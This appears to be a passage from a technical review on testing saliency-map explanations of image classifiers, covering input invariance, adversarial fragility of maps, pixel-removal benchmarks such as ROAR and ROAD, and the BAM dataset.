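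## Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

A randomization test changes what a network has learned and checks whether the saliency map changes too. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) instead changed the numbers that encode a picture, adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed exactly the same, and checked whether the map also stayed the same. They call this requirement input invariance, and a method that fails it is responding to something that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

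### Shifting the input and canceling the shift

Some software stores black as 0 and white as 1, and some stores black as −1 and white as 0. The second encoding is the first with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and the picture is the same. More generally, let m be a list of constants, one per pixel, that someone adds to every image. Before its ReLU, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b computes w · x + b. If the new bias is b − w · m, the unit computes the same value for the shifted image:

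$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

This holds for every first-layer unit, so the later layers and the output are also unchanged. The gradient with respect to each pixel stays the same too, because the weights are the same and the same ReLUs are active.

A single unit with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0 outputs 2 − 1 = 1 for the image (1, 1). The shift m = (−1, −1) turns the image into (0, 0), and changing the bias to 1 keeps the output at 0 + 1 = 1. The gradient is (2, −1) in both encodings, but gradient times input changes from (2, −1) to (0, 0). The second map is zero for both pixels because the whole output now comes from the bias, which the map leaves out.

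### The MNIST experiments

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first-layer biases. The paper calls the network convolutional but describes three fully connected layers of 1,024 ReLU units each. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. In another experiment, they added a checkerboard pattern to every digit and again adjusted the biases to cancel it.

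| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Same map | Not tested |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different map |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different map | Different map |
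| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

The plain gradient would pass the checkerboard test too, since the derivation above holds for any m. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

The two baselines for integrated gradients behave differently because only the black one is the same picture in both encodings. An image of zeros is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the second map measures each pixel's contribution relative to a white picture. The black baseline stays black because Kindermans and colleagues set all its pixels to the lowest value in the dataset, which moves from 0 to −1 with the data. Gradient times input has a similar problem to the zero baseline, because it gives the black background a score of zero in the first encoding and fully white strokes a score of zero in the second.

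That baseline has the same value everywhere, so it cannot compensate for a shift that differs between pixels. In the two-pixel example, the shift m = (1, 0) turns the image into (2, 1) and the bias into −2, and the output is still 1. The lowest value in the dataset is still 0, so the baseline is (0, 0) and integrated gradients gives (4, −1) instead of (2, −1). The extra 2 is the shift in the first pixel times that pixel's weight. On the digits, the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

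The team also chose a shift that would make a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient times input map for one particular digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared with gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients under both baselines, but not with PatternAttribution. Editing the picture isn't enough to do this, because the network's biases must also be changed. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice a similar manipulation in a model for audio or text.

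### Why PatternAttribution survives the shifts

PatternAttribution uses the data to estimate which direction in the input carries the signal that a unit responds to. For a linear unit with output y, the direction a and the scores are

$$a = \frac{\text{cov}(x, y)}{w\cdot\text{cov}(x, y)}, \qquad \text{scores} = (w\odot a)\,y$$

Adding a constant to every image changes neither the covariance nor the output, so the scores stay the same. Suppose the two pixels in the example vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Then the covariance is (2, −1) and a is (0.4, −0.2). For an output of 1, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in every encoding.

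Passing the shift test does not make PatternAttribution faithful. Sixt and colleagues found that its maps hardly depend on the weights of a network's later layers. In one of their examples, randomizing the last layer only reversed the signs in the map. Guided backpropagation also passes the shift test and fails the randomization test, so a method needs to pass both.

### Moving the baseline with the data

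Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, considers the comparison between the black and all-zero baselines unfair because only the black one shifts with the data. When Tan shifted every pixel and the zero baseline by 0.5, Integrated Gradients produced the original map again.

The algebra supports this reply for any shift. If the image and the baseline both move by m, the difference between them stays the same:

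$$(x+m)-(x'+m) = x - x'$$

Each point on the path also moves by m, and the adjusted network has the same gradient there as the original had at the old point. Both factors in the formula for integrated gradients therefore stay the same. In the checkerboard-style example, moving the baseline to (1, 0) restores the scores (2, −1). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's axiom about changes of units includes the same condition.

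Tan nevertheless reports that moving the baseline did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift, which changes only some pixels. Tan's explanation relies on curves of the network's uncertainty for images with the same value in every pixel. A cross-shaped shift makes those images non-uniform, so the curves leave out the shifted versions. If the biases cancel the shift exactly, the maps must match, so the reported difference probably comes from how the experiment applied the shift.

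Convolutional layers are one possible cause, since Tan trained both convolutional and fully connected networks. A convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position. If the filter (2, −1) slides along a row with the shift 1, 0, 1, 0, then w · m is 2 at the first position and −1 at the next, so no single bias can cancel both. To compensate exactly for an uneven shift, the network would need a separate bias for each position, or an extra step that subtracts m before the first layer.

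Integrated gradients fails in these cases when a user changes the encoding without converting the baseline. Sarpong and Commey likewise attribute sensitivity to the baseline to people requesting results without specifying one. The mistake is easy to make because a program that fills the baseline with zeros will use a black image for one dataset and a white or gray one for another.

Gradient times input has no baseline to convert, so Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data first. For example, if both versions of the software subtract the average training image, they pass the same numbers to the network and get the same map. The team warns that normalizing does not protect against every transformation.

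Rescaling the pixels changes some saliency maps but not others. If the software stores pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and divides the first-layer weights by 255, the outputs and gradient times input stay the same, but the plain gradient becomes 255 times smaller. This change isn't visible in a heatmap if every pixel is scaled by the same factor. But if the software scales red, green and blue by different amounts, their relative scores in the gradient map change. A method that passes a shift test may therefore still be sensitive to other changes of encoding.

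### Small changes to the picture

In the shift experiments, both networks treat every picture the same way, so only the method or its baseline can explain a difference between the maps. When the picture changes, the maps may also differ because the model is really responding to different things. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) kept the network fixed and looked for changes to the picture that a person couldn't see and that would alter the map without changing the label. It tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact ImageNet classifier, had labeled correctly.

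As a control, they moved every pixel value up or down at random by a fixed amount. When that amount was 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. The random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, so the low overlap exaggerates how different they would look.

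Changes the team optimized to alter the map had much larger effects within the same limit. In one example, the highlights moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it while the label stayed the same. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. Maps for the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, were also harder to manipulate.

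Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility through the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. If δ is a small change to the image, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

The gradient map never changes in a linear model, because the Hessian H is zero. In a nonlinear model, it can change when tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a unit has d weights, each of size 1/√d. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the weighted sum by 0.01√d, which is 0.1 for 100 pixels and about 2.2 for 50,000.

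Ghorbani and colleagues use a single unit like this as their simplest fragile model, but it would not change the look of a heatmap. Its gradient always points along the same weights, so all the scores grow or shrink together. For pixels to change rank, different parts of the network have to respond separately. A network that computes the larger of two pixel values, max(x₁, x₂), is enough:

| Image | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients, black baseline |
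|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.51) |

Each pixel changes by only 0.01 and the output doesn't change at all, yet all the credit moves from one pixel to the other.

### The curvature of the output surface

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and altered pictures so that their maps resembled those of unrelated pictures. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog slightly so that its map looked like the map for a cat. They ran 100 such trials on VGG-16 for each of six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. Every picture kept its label, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. PatternAttribution, which had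 withstood all the constant shifts, failed here too. The team got comparable results with three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation starts from the set of all images that produce the same output. For max(x₁, x₂) and an output of 0.51, these images form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (0.51, 0.51). The gradient is perpendicular to the line the image is on, so it turns by 90 degrees when the image moves around the corner. In a real network, the set is a surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the gradient is still perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, the saliency map can change a great deal over a short distance. On a circle of radius r, the perpendicular turns by d/r radians over a distance d, so it turns faster on a smaller circle.

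A ReLU network has corners, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proved their result for networks that use a rounded version of the ReLU, called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large β gives nearly a ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle bend. Let h be the gradient map, rescaled to length 1, and let p and p₀ be two images with the same output. Under mild conditions,

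$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0) \le \beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here λ_max is the largest curvature in the region, d is the distance between the images along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. Lowering β lowers the limit on how much the map can change. The distance along a winding surface can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two pictures that look the same may be far apart along the surface. The theorem covers only the plain gradient, and because it gives only an upper limit, it does not prove that a network with high curvature must have fragile maps.

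The proposed remedy is to compute the map from a copy of the network that has softplus units with β around 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. In the two-pixel example, rounding the corner with β = 1 makes the two gradients nearly equal, at about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). In tests with the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, lowering β brought the map of a manipulated picture back close to the original map. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 gradient computations, while the softplus network needs one. Both kinds of smoothing were also more resistant to manipulations designed to defeat them.

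As with SmoothGrad, the map then describes a smoothed function. At (0.51, 0.50), it gives the two pixels almost equal scores, even though slightly changing the second doesn't affect the actual output. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that, at small β, gradient maps resemble those of guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. Versions of all three have failed randomization tests, so the smoothed maps should be tested this way too. Resistance to manipulation isn't evidence that a map is faithful, since a program that always returned the same picture would also be perfectly resistant.

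Developers can also train a model to give misleading maps, as a 2019 paper cited in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) showed.

### Whether the method or the model is unstable

A gradient map is supposed to show how sensitive the network is at a particular input. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that it does this correctly both before and after the change, so they do not conclude that the saliency methods are broken. The map changes because the network behaves differently at the two pictures. The max example supports this, since raising the first pixel by 0.005 raises the output at (0.51, 0.50) but has no effect at (0.50, 0.51), as the two gradients indicate.

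Training a different network can also improve the maps. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) links gradient maps in which structures from the photograph are easier to recognize to networks whose predictions are hard to change with small, deliberate alterations to the image. This is evidence that part of the problem lies in the model.

An accurate but unstable map can still be useless. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the maps for two indistinguishable scans highlight different places, the doctor cannot act on either map, even if both describe the network correctly.

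Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that common stability scores count the model's weaknesses against the saliency method, because they compare maps for pictures that look alike to people but may not be alike to the network. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted label in about half the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it in 85%. They propose comparing maps only between nearby images that get the same label and similar logits. For each picture they train a small image generator to produce such neighbors, then average the distance between the maps.

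They tested this score on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. The MNIST networks, for example, were 99.1% and 69.0% accurate. The new score ranked the saliency methods in the same order for both networks, while an older measure of sensitivity did not. On CIFAR-10, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one.

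A consistent ranking is weaker support than it seems, because it could partly reflect which methods produce small attributions. The score is defined using the raw distance between maps, so halving all of a method's attributions would improve its result without changing the heatmap. In the paper's example pictures, the logit can also differ by up to 5. If the other logits stay fixed, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the class by almost 150, so the outputs need not be very similar.

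Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by replacing sets of pixels with baseline values and checking whether the change in the logit matched the sum of the attributions. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. This fits the concern that smoothing hides real behavior, although the fidelity test favors integrated gradients, which is designed to account for the difference from a baseline. They don't settle whether there is a general trade-off between stability and fidelity.

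Researchers also use "stable" for other properties. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines an explanation as a selected set of features and calls it stable if adding a few more features doesn't change the prediction. Even for a stable explanation, a slightly different picture could lead to a different selection.

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that a map's stability depends on the model and the method together, not on either alone. They trained three chest X-ray classifiers in two phases, first with most of each network frozen and then with more layers free to change. Using LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, they compared maps from the two phases on 2,430 images that all three classifiers labeled correctly both times. The table gives the overlap between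 the regions highlighted before and after the second phase, where 1 means identical regions.

| Classifier | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears to be the most stable classifier under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two classifiers trade places, although Elangovan and Ting call the result a complete reversal. The experiment changes the classifier's weights and keeps the picture the same, so a changed map may correctly show that the classifier now uses different evidence. The results do support Elangovan and Ting's advice to name the method in any claim about stability and to test at least two methods before making a general claim.

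Retraining can change how features are ranked even when the new models are about as accurate as the old ones. One experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* used 30 models trained on artificial data with two groups of five strongly correlated features. When the two classes were equally common, 7 of the 20 pairs of features within the groups had an unstable order, and the least stable pair switched order in up to 48% of comparisons. When one class was five times as common as the other, all 20 pairs were unstable. If each model really relies on a different feature, the rankings can disagree without any of them being wrong.

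One response is to report how much the attributions vary instead of publishing a single map. *RoSHAP* (2026) does this for SHAP by repeating the analysis on resampled data and favoring features whose scores are consistently high. For CIFAR-10 images, the output includes a map of each region's variability over 50 runs. The method so far covers variation from the choice of data but not from randomness in the model, and the repeated runs take more computation than a single attribution.

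## Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining

A map can stay the same from one picture to the next and still highlight pixels that the classifier ignores. A more direct check is to remove the highlighted pixels and see how the prediction changes. Binder and colleagues used this kind of test when arguing that randomization tests underrate guided backpropagation.

### Deletion and insertion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an earlier test for black-and-white images to color photographs. The tester replaces parts of an image one after another, starting with those that score highest in the saliency map, and records the class score after each step. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write the result for L steps as

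$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle$$

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. If a class probability of 0.9 falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three steps, the image scores (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.425. Higher is better. By this measure, Samek and colleagues found layer-wise relevance propagation better than gradient maps and deconvolution on three collections of photographs.

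In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) call this kind of test "deletion". They pair it with "insertion", which starts from an empty or blurred picture and puts the pixels back in order of importance. For each test, they plot the class probability against the share of pixels changed. A good map should give a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve.

The tester has to replace the removed pixels with something. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant color rather than a blur for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred picture, because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval patch that might look like a balloon.

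The balloon illustrates Sundararajan and colleagues' earlier objection that a score may fall because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

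### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues made retraining part of the test, which they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels with the mean color.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
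4. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A better map should produce a larger drop in accuracy. Two controls, random pixel selection and the Sobel filter (a standard edge detector), do not use the network.

The team trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They tested 18 versions of the saliency methods and also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and replacing the rest. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The table gives the accuracy on Food 101, where a network trained on unaltered pictures reached 84.54%. The SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad maps here combine plain gradients from 15 noisy copies of each picture.

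| Pixels removed by | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80.66 | 75.80 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 81.17 | 78.91 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 83.79 | 83.09 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 80.06 | 77.25 | 75.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.01 | 83.78 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.97 | 83.97 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 79.29 | 64.83 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 79.55 | 67.40 | 15.69 |

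Removing the pixels that integrated gradients or the plain gradient ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. On ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed, accuracy was 63.53% for random removal, 66.75% for the plain gradient, 68.20% for integrated gradients and 70.38% for guided backpropagation. Hooker and colleagues write that all three methods did worse than random at every level, but in their figures, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets with 10% removed.

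SmoothGrad did no better than the single gradient map, although it needs 15 times the computation. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, greatly improved the result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the picture. They did not settle why the two methods did better.

The basic methods did poorly partly because the test ranked pixels by signed score, so strongly negative pixels were among the last to be removed. When the team squared the scores of a single map before ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. The often-repeated finding that these methods are no better than chance therefore applies to rankings that keep the sign.

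### What retraining measures and what it misses

Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal the label, and a third, x₃, is noise. The model predicts the sign of x₁ and ignores the other two. Replacing features with their mean, 0, gives these accuracies:

| Features replaced | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50% | 100% |
| x₂ | 100% | 100% |
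| x₃ | 100% | 100% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 50% | 50% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 50% | 100% |

Retraining measures how much information about the label is left in the data, so it detects a map that ranks noise highly. But when two features carry the same information, it cannot show which one the original model used, because the new model learns from whichever remains. The test can even score the wrong map higher, since a larger drop in accuracy counts as better. Suppose x₁ and x₂ carry the same information, x₃ is noise, and the model uses only x₁. A faithful map gives x₂ and x₃ zero each, so x₃ may rank second by chance, and accuracy then stays at 100% after the top two features are removed. With a map that ranks x₂ first and x₁ second, accuracy falls to 50%.

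Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when an image contains the same information in several places, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. This is one reason they remove pixels at several levels. They also say the test does not suit models that use only some of their inputs, unless the tester recomputes the maps after each retraining. They consider deep networks exempt from this limitation because every input can contribute to the prediction.

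Hooker and colleagues' own experiment on artificial data shows how far the retrained model can differ from the original. They generated 16 features, of which only four depended on the label, and ranked them in the worst possible order, with those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the other 12. With retraining, it held until 75% of the features were gone, which they take as the correct result for a bad ranking. However, all 16 features share a noise term, and a linear model can use the 12 to subtract that noise from the four that depend on the label. The original model did rely on the 12, so the fall in accuracy without retraining was not only an artifact.

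The same difficulty arises for saliency methods that train a second network to mask out parts of an image. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) point out in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* that masks trained against one fixed classifier explain that classifier. If the masks are instead trained against a pool of continually retrained classifiers, they show what any such model might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a particular one.

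### How the shape of the hole gives away the label

Suppose a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good saliency map marks the object, so the tester paints over it and retrains the network. The retrained network can still classify the pictures by using the position of the painted area. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the test gives the good map a bad score.

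Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separated this leak from the information in the remaining pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

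The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The tester wants to measure only I(C; x′ | M), the information about the class in the remaining pixel values. The shape of the mask adds I(C; M), and the subtracted term cancels this only if the mask can't be inferred from the altered image. A constant fill color hides almost nothing of the mask, since a small network could tell the replaced pixels from the original ones with almost no errors.

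To measure how much information about the class the masks leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

A leak of this size may explain an odd pair of results from Hooker and colleagues. On Birdsnap, removing the top 90% of pixels by that same combination of methods left an accuracy of 64.54%, one of the worst results. Keeping only the top 10% gave 65.36%, the best result, compared with 37.24% for a random 10%. If the shape of the mask reveals the bird in both tests, a method can do badly in the first and well in the second.

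Rong and colleagues' ROAD ("remove and debias") test makes the replaced pixels harder to spot. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. The four neighbors that share a side with the pixel get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. If the side neighbors have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all the missing values together.

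The ROAD paper compared eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a constant fill and retraining, the rankings of the methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's fill, it was 0.61. ROAD's fill also made retraining matter much less. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds and means that the original model is the one tested.

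The new fill also changed how the methods ranked. When the most important pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad moved from last place to first among the versions of integrated gradients, and the squared and variance versions came last. For guided backpropagation, those two versions still did well. The large advantage that Hooker and colleagues found for squaring and variance thus depends on the base method, the dataset and the fill. Even when two tests rank the methods the same way, the ranking may be wrong, because both tests can share a bias.

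### Compact regions do more damage

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. Without using any saliency map, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from each photograph in a set of bird pictures, then retrained. With half of each picture removed, accuracy was 70.99% for scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. Neighboring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

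A saliency method can therefore improve its score by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods on three datasets. Blurring lowered the accuracy after retraining, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurring uses neither the picture nor the network, so it cannot add information about the network to a map. It can still make a map more useful for finding regions, so the better scores may be deserved, but they aren't evidence that the map reveals more about the network.

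This makes the success of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad harder to interpret, because they tended to remove whole objects. Such methods can easily beat a control that removes scattered random pixels, and removing a random rectangle would be a harder test. The same caution applies to the ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), where Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs, did well and integrated gradients did poorly. The experiment needed 120 retrainings, which would have taken too much computation on ImageNet.

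### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues asked whether tests without retraining give consistent answers at all. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. Their measure of consistency was Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is how much the ranking of the methods differs from image to image and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones 0, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48. A method that wins on average may therefore lose on the particular image that a user cares about.

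The average ranking also depended on details of the test. When the test removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest with a mean-color fill, and SHAP ranked highest with random colors. When it removed the least important pixels first, gradient times input ranked last, and even the edge detector was among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to areas of uniform color, and painting over such areas removes little that a classifier needs. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one small network, and they present their results as a warning that these scores can be unreliable, not proof that they always are.

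*Back to the Baseline* (2025) also finds that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on the fill. Researchers still use both tests, but some now vary the fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages the results over black, mean-color and blurred fills, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of alteration. An average depends less on any one fill, but it can hide disagreement between fills.

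Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, checked how evaluation methods score deliberately meaningless maps, such as random values. ROAD gave these maps low scores on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Average Drop, a common alternative, multiplies the picture by the map and measures how far the class probability falls, and it gives its best score to a map that marks every pixel as fully important. ROAD, however, uses only the order of the pixels' scores. Three pixels with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get the same result as three with 0.9, 0.89 and 0.88, although the first heatmap would single out one pixel and the second would show all three as about equally important.

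## Datasets built so that the right explanation is known

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of pixel removal by building datasets in which they know which feature a classifier should use. For example, they could label pictures by coin toss and then put a watermark on every picture in one class. A classifier can only beat chance by using the watermark, so a good saliency map should highlight it. If they instead put the watermark on every picture in both classes, it carries no information about the label, and a good map should mostly leave it unhighlighted.

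In both designs, a network may ignore a useful feature or pick up a useless one by accident, so researchers usually remove the feature from the test pictures and measure the accuracy again. If accuracy does not fall, the network does not need the feature. A fall is harder to interpret, because it may happen only because the altered pictures differ from those the network was trained on. Google researchers had tried this approach on a small scale, with captions printed on photographs, when they introduced concept activation vectors.

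### Pasting dogs into bamboo forests

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019), both at Google Brain, turned the idea into a public benchmark called BAM. They cut objects out of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs of everyday things, and pasted them into scenes from MiniPlaces, a collection of pictures of places. Ten kinds of object, including dogs and backpacks, appear in ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 pictures of each combination and 100,000 in total. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene, placed it at random, and left out scenes that already contained one of the ten kinds of object.

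Every picture has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 network on each set of labels and tested both networks on complete and partial pictures. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a gray background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

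The scene classifier does slightly better without the objects, so they don't help it and may hurt it, while the object classifier depends on them. A saliency method should therefore give a pasted dog a much higher score for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

For finer control, Yang and Kim defined the commonality k of a feature as the share of classes in which it always appears. With ten scene classes, a dog that appears in every bamboo forest image and in no other scene has a commonality of 0.1. If every bedroom and corn field image also contains a dog, its commonality is 0.3. Seeing a dog narrows the ten scenes down to 10k, so a dog is most useful for identifying the scene when k is small and useless when k is 1.

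They trained ten scene classifiers with k from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested each on bamboo forests with and without the dog. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when k was 0.6 or less, but by at most 2 points when k was 0.7 or more. The dog's importance therefore dropped in one step. Even at k = 0.1, the classifier recognized 78% of the bamboo forests without a dog, so it was also using the scenery.

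### Three measures of false positives

BAM tests for false positives, meaning maps that give high scores to unimportant features. Let e be the saliency map for network f and picture x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let I be 1 inside a region c and 0 outside it. The region's average score in one picture, and its average over a set X of correctly classified pictures, are

$$g_c(f,x) = \frac{\sum_i I_i\,e_i(f,x)}{\sum_i I_i}, \qquad G_c(f,X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} g_c(f,x)$$

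The model contrast score (MCS) compares two networks on the same pictures:

$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_1,X) - G_c(f_2,X)$$

Here f₁ is the network that depends more on the object, and a higher score is better. If the objects average 0.6 in the object classifier's maps and 0.2 in the scene classifier's maps, the score is 0.4.

The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene classifier and compares two pictures, one with the object and one without. It is the share of N such pairs in which the object scores lower than the scenery it covers:

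$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\big[g_c(f,x_{\text{with}}) < g_c(f,x_{\text{without}})\big]$$

Random regions give about 50%. For most pictures, removing the object made the classifier more confident, which supports the expected order. For the rest, confidence stayed about the same, so a perfect method might not reach 100%.

The input independence rate (IIR) adds a patch δ that looks like a dog but hardly affects the output. Yang and Kim start from a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels to minimize

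$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| - \eta\,\|\delta\| + R$$

The first term keeps the logits the same, the second, with a small weight η, stops the patch from fading away, and R keeps it looking natural. In one example the logits moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with an original length of 31.9. Let a be the region's average score in the original picture and b its average score once the patch is there. The measure is the share of N pictures in which the score changes by less than a fraction t of its original value:

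$$\text{IIR} = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } |b-a| < t\,a}{N}$$

Yang and Kim set t to 10%, since they could clearly see larger changes in some of the maps.

### Which methods did well on BAM

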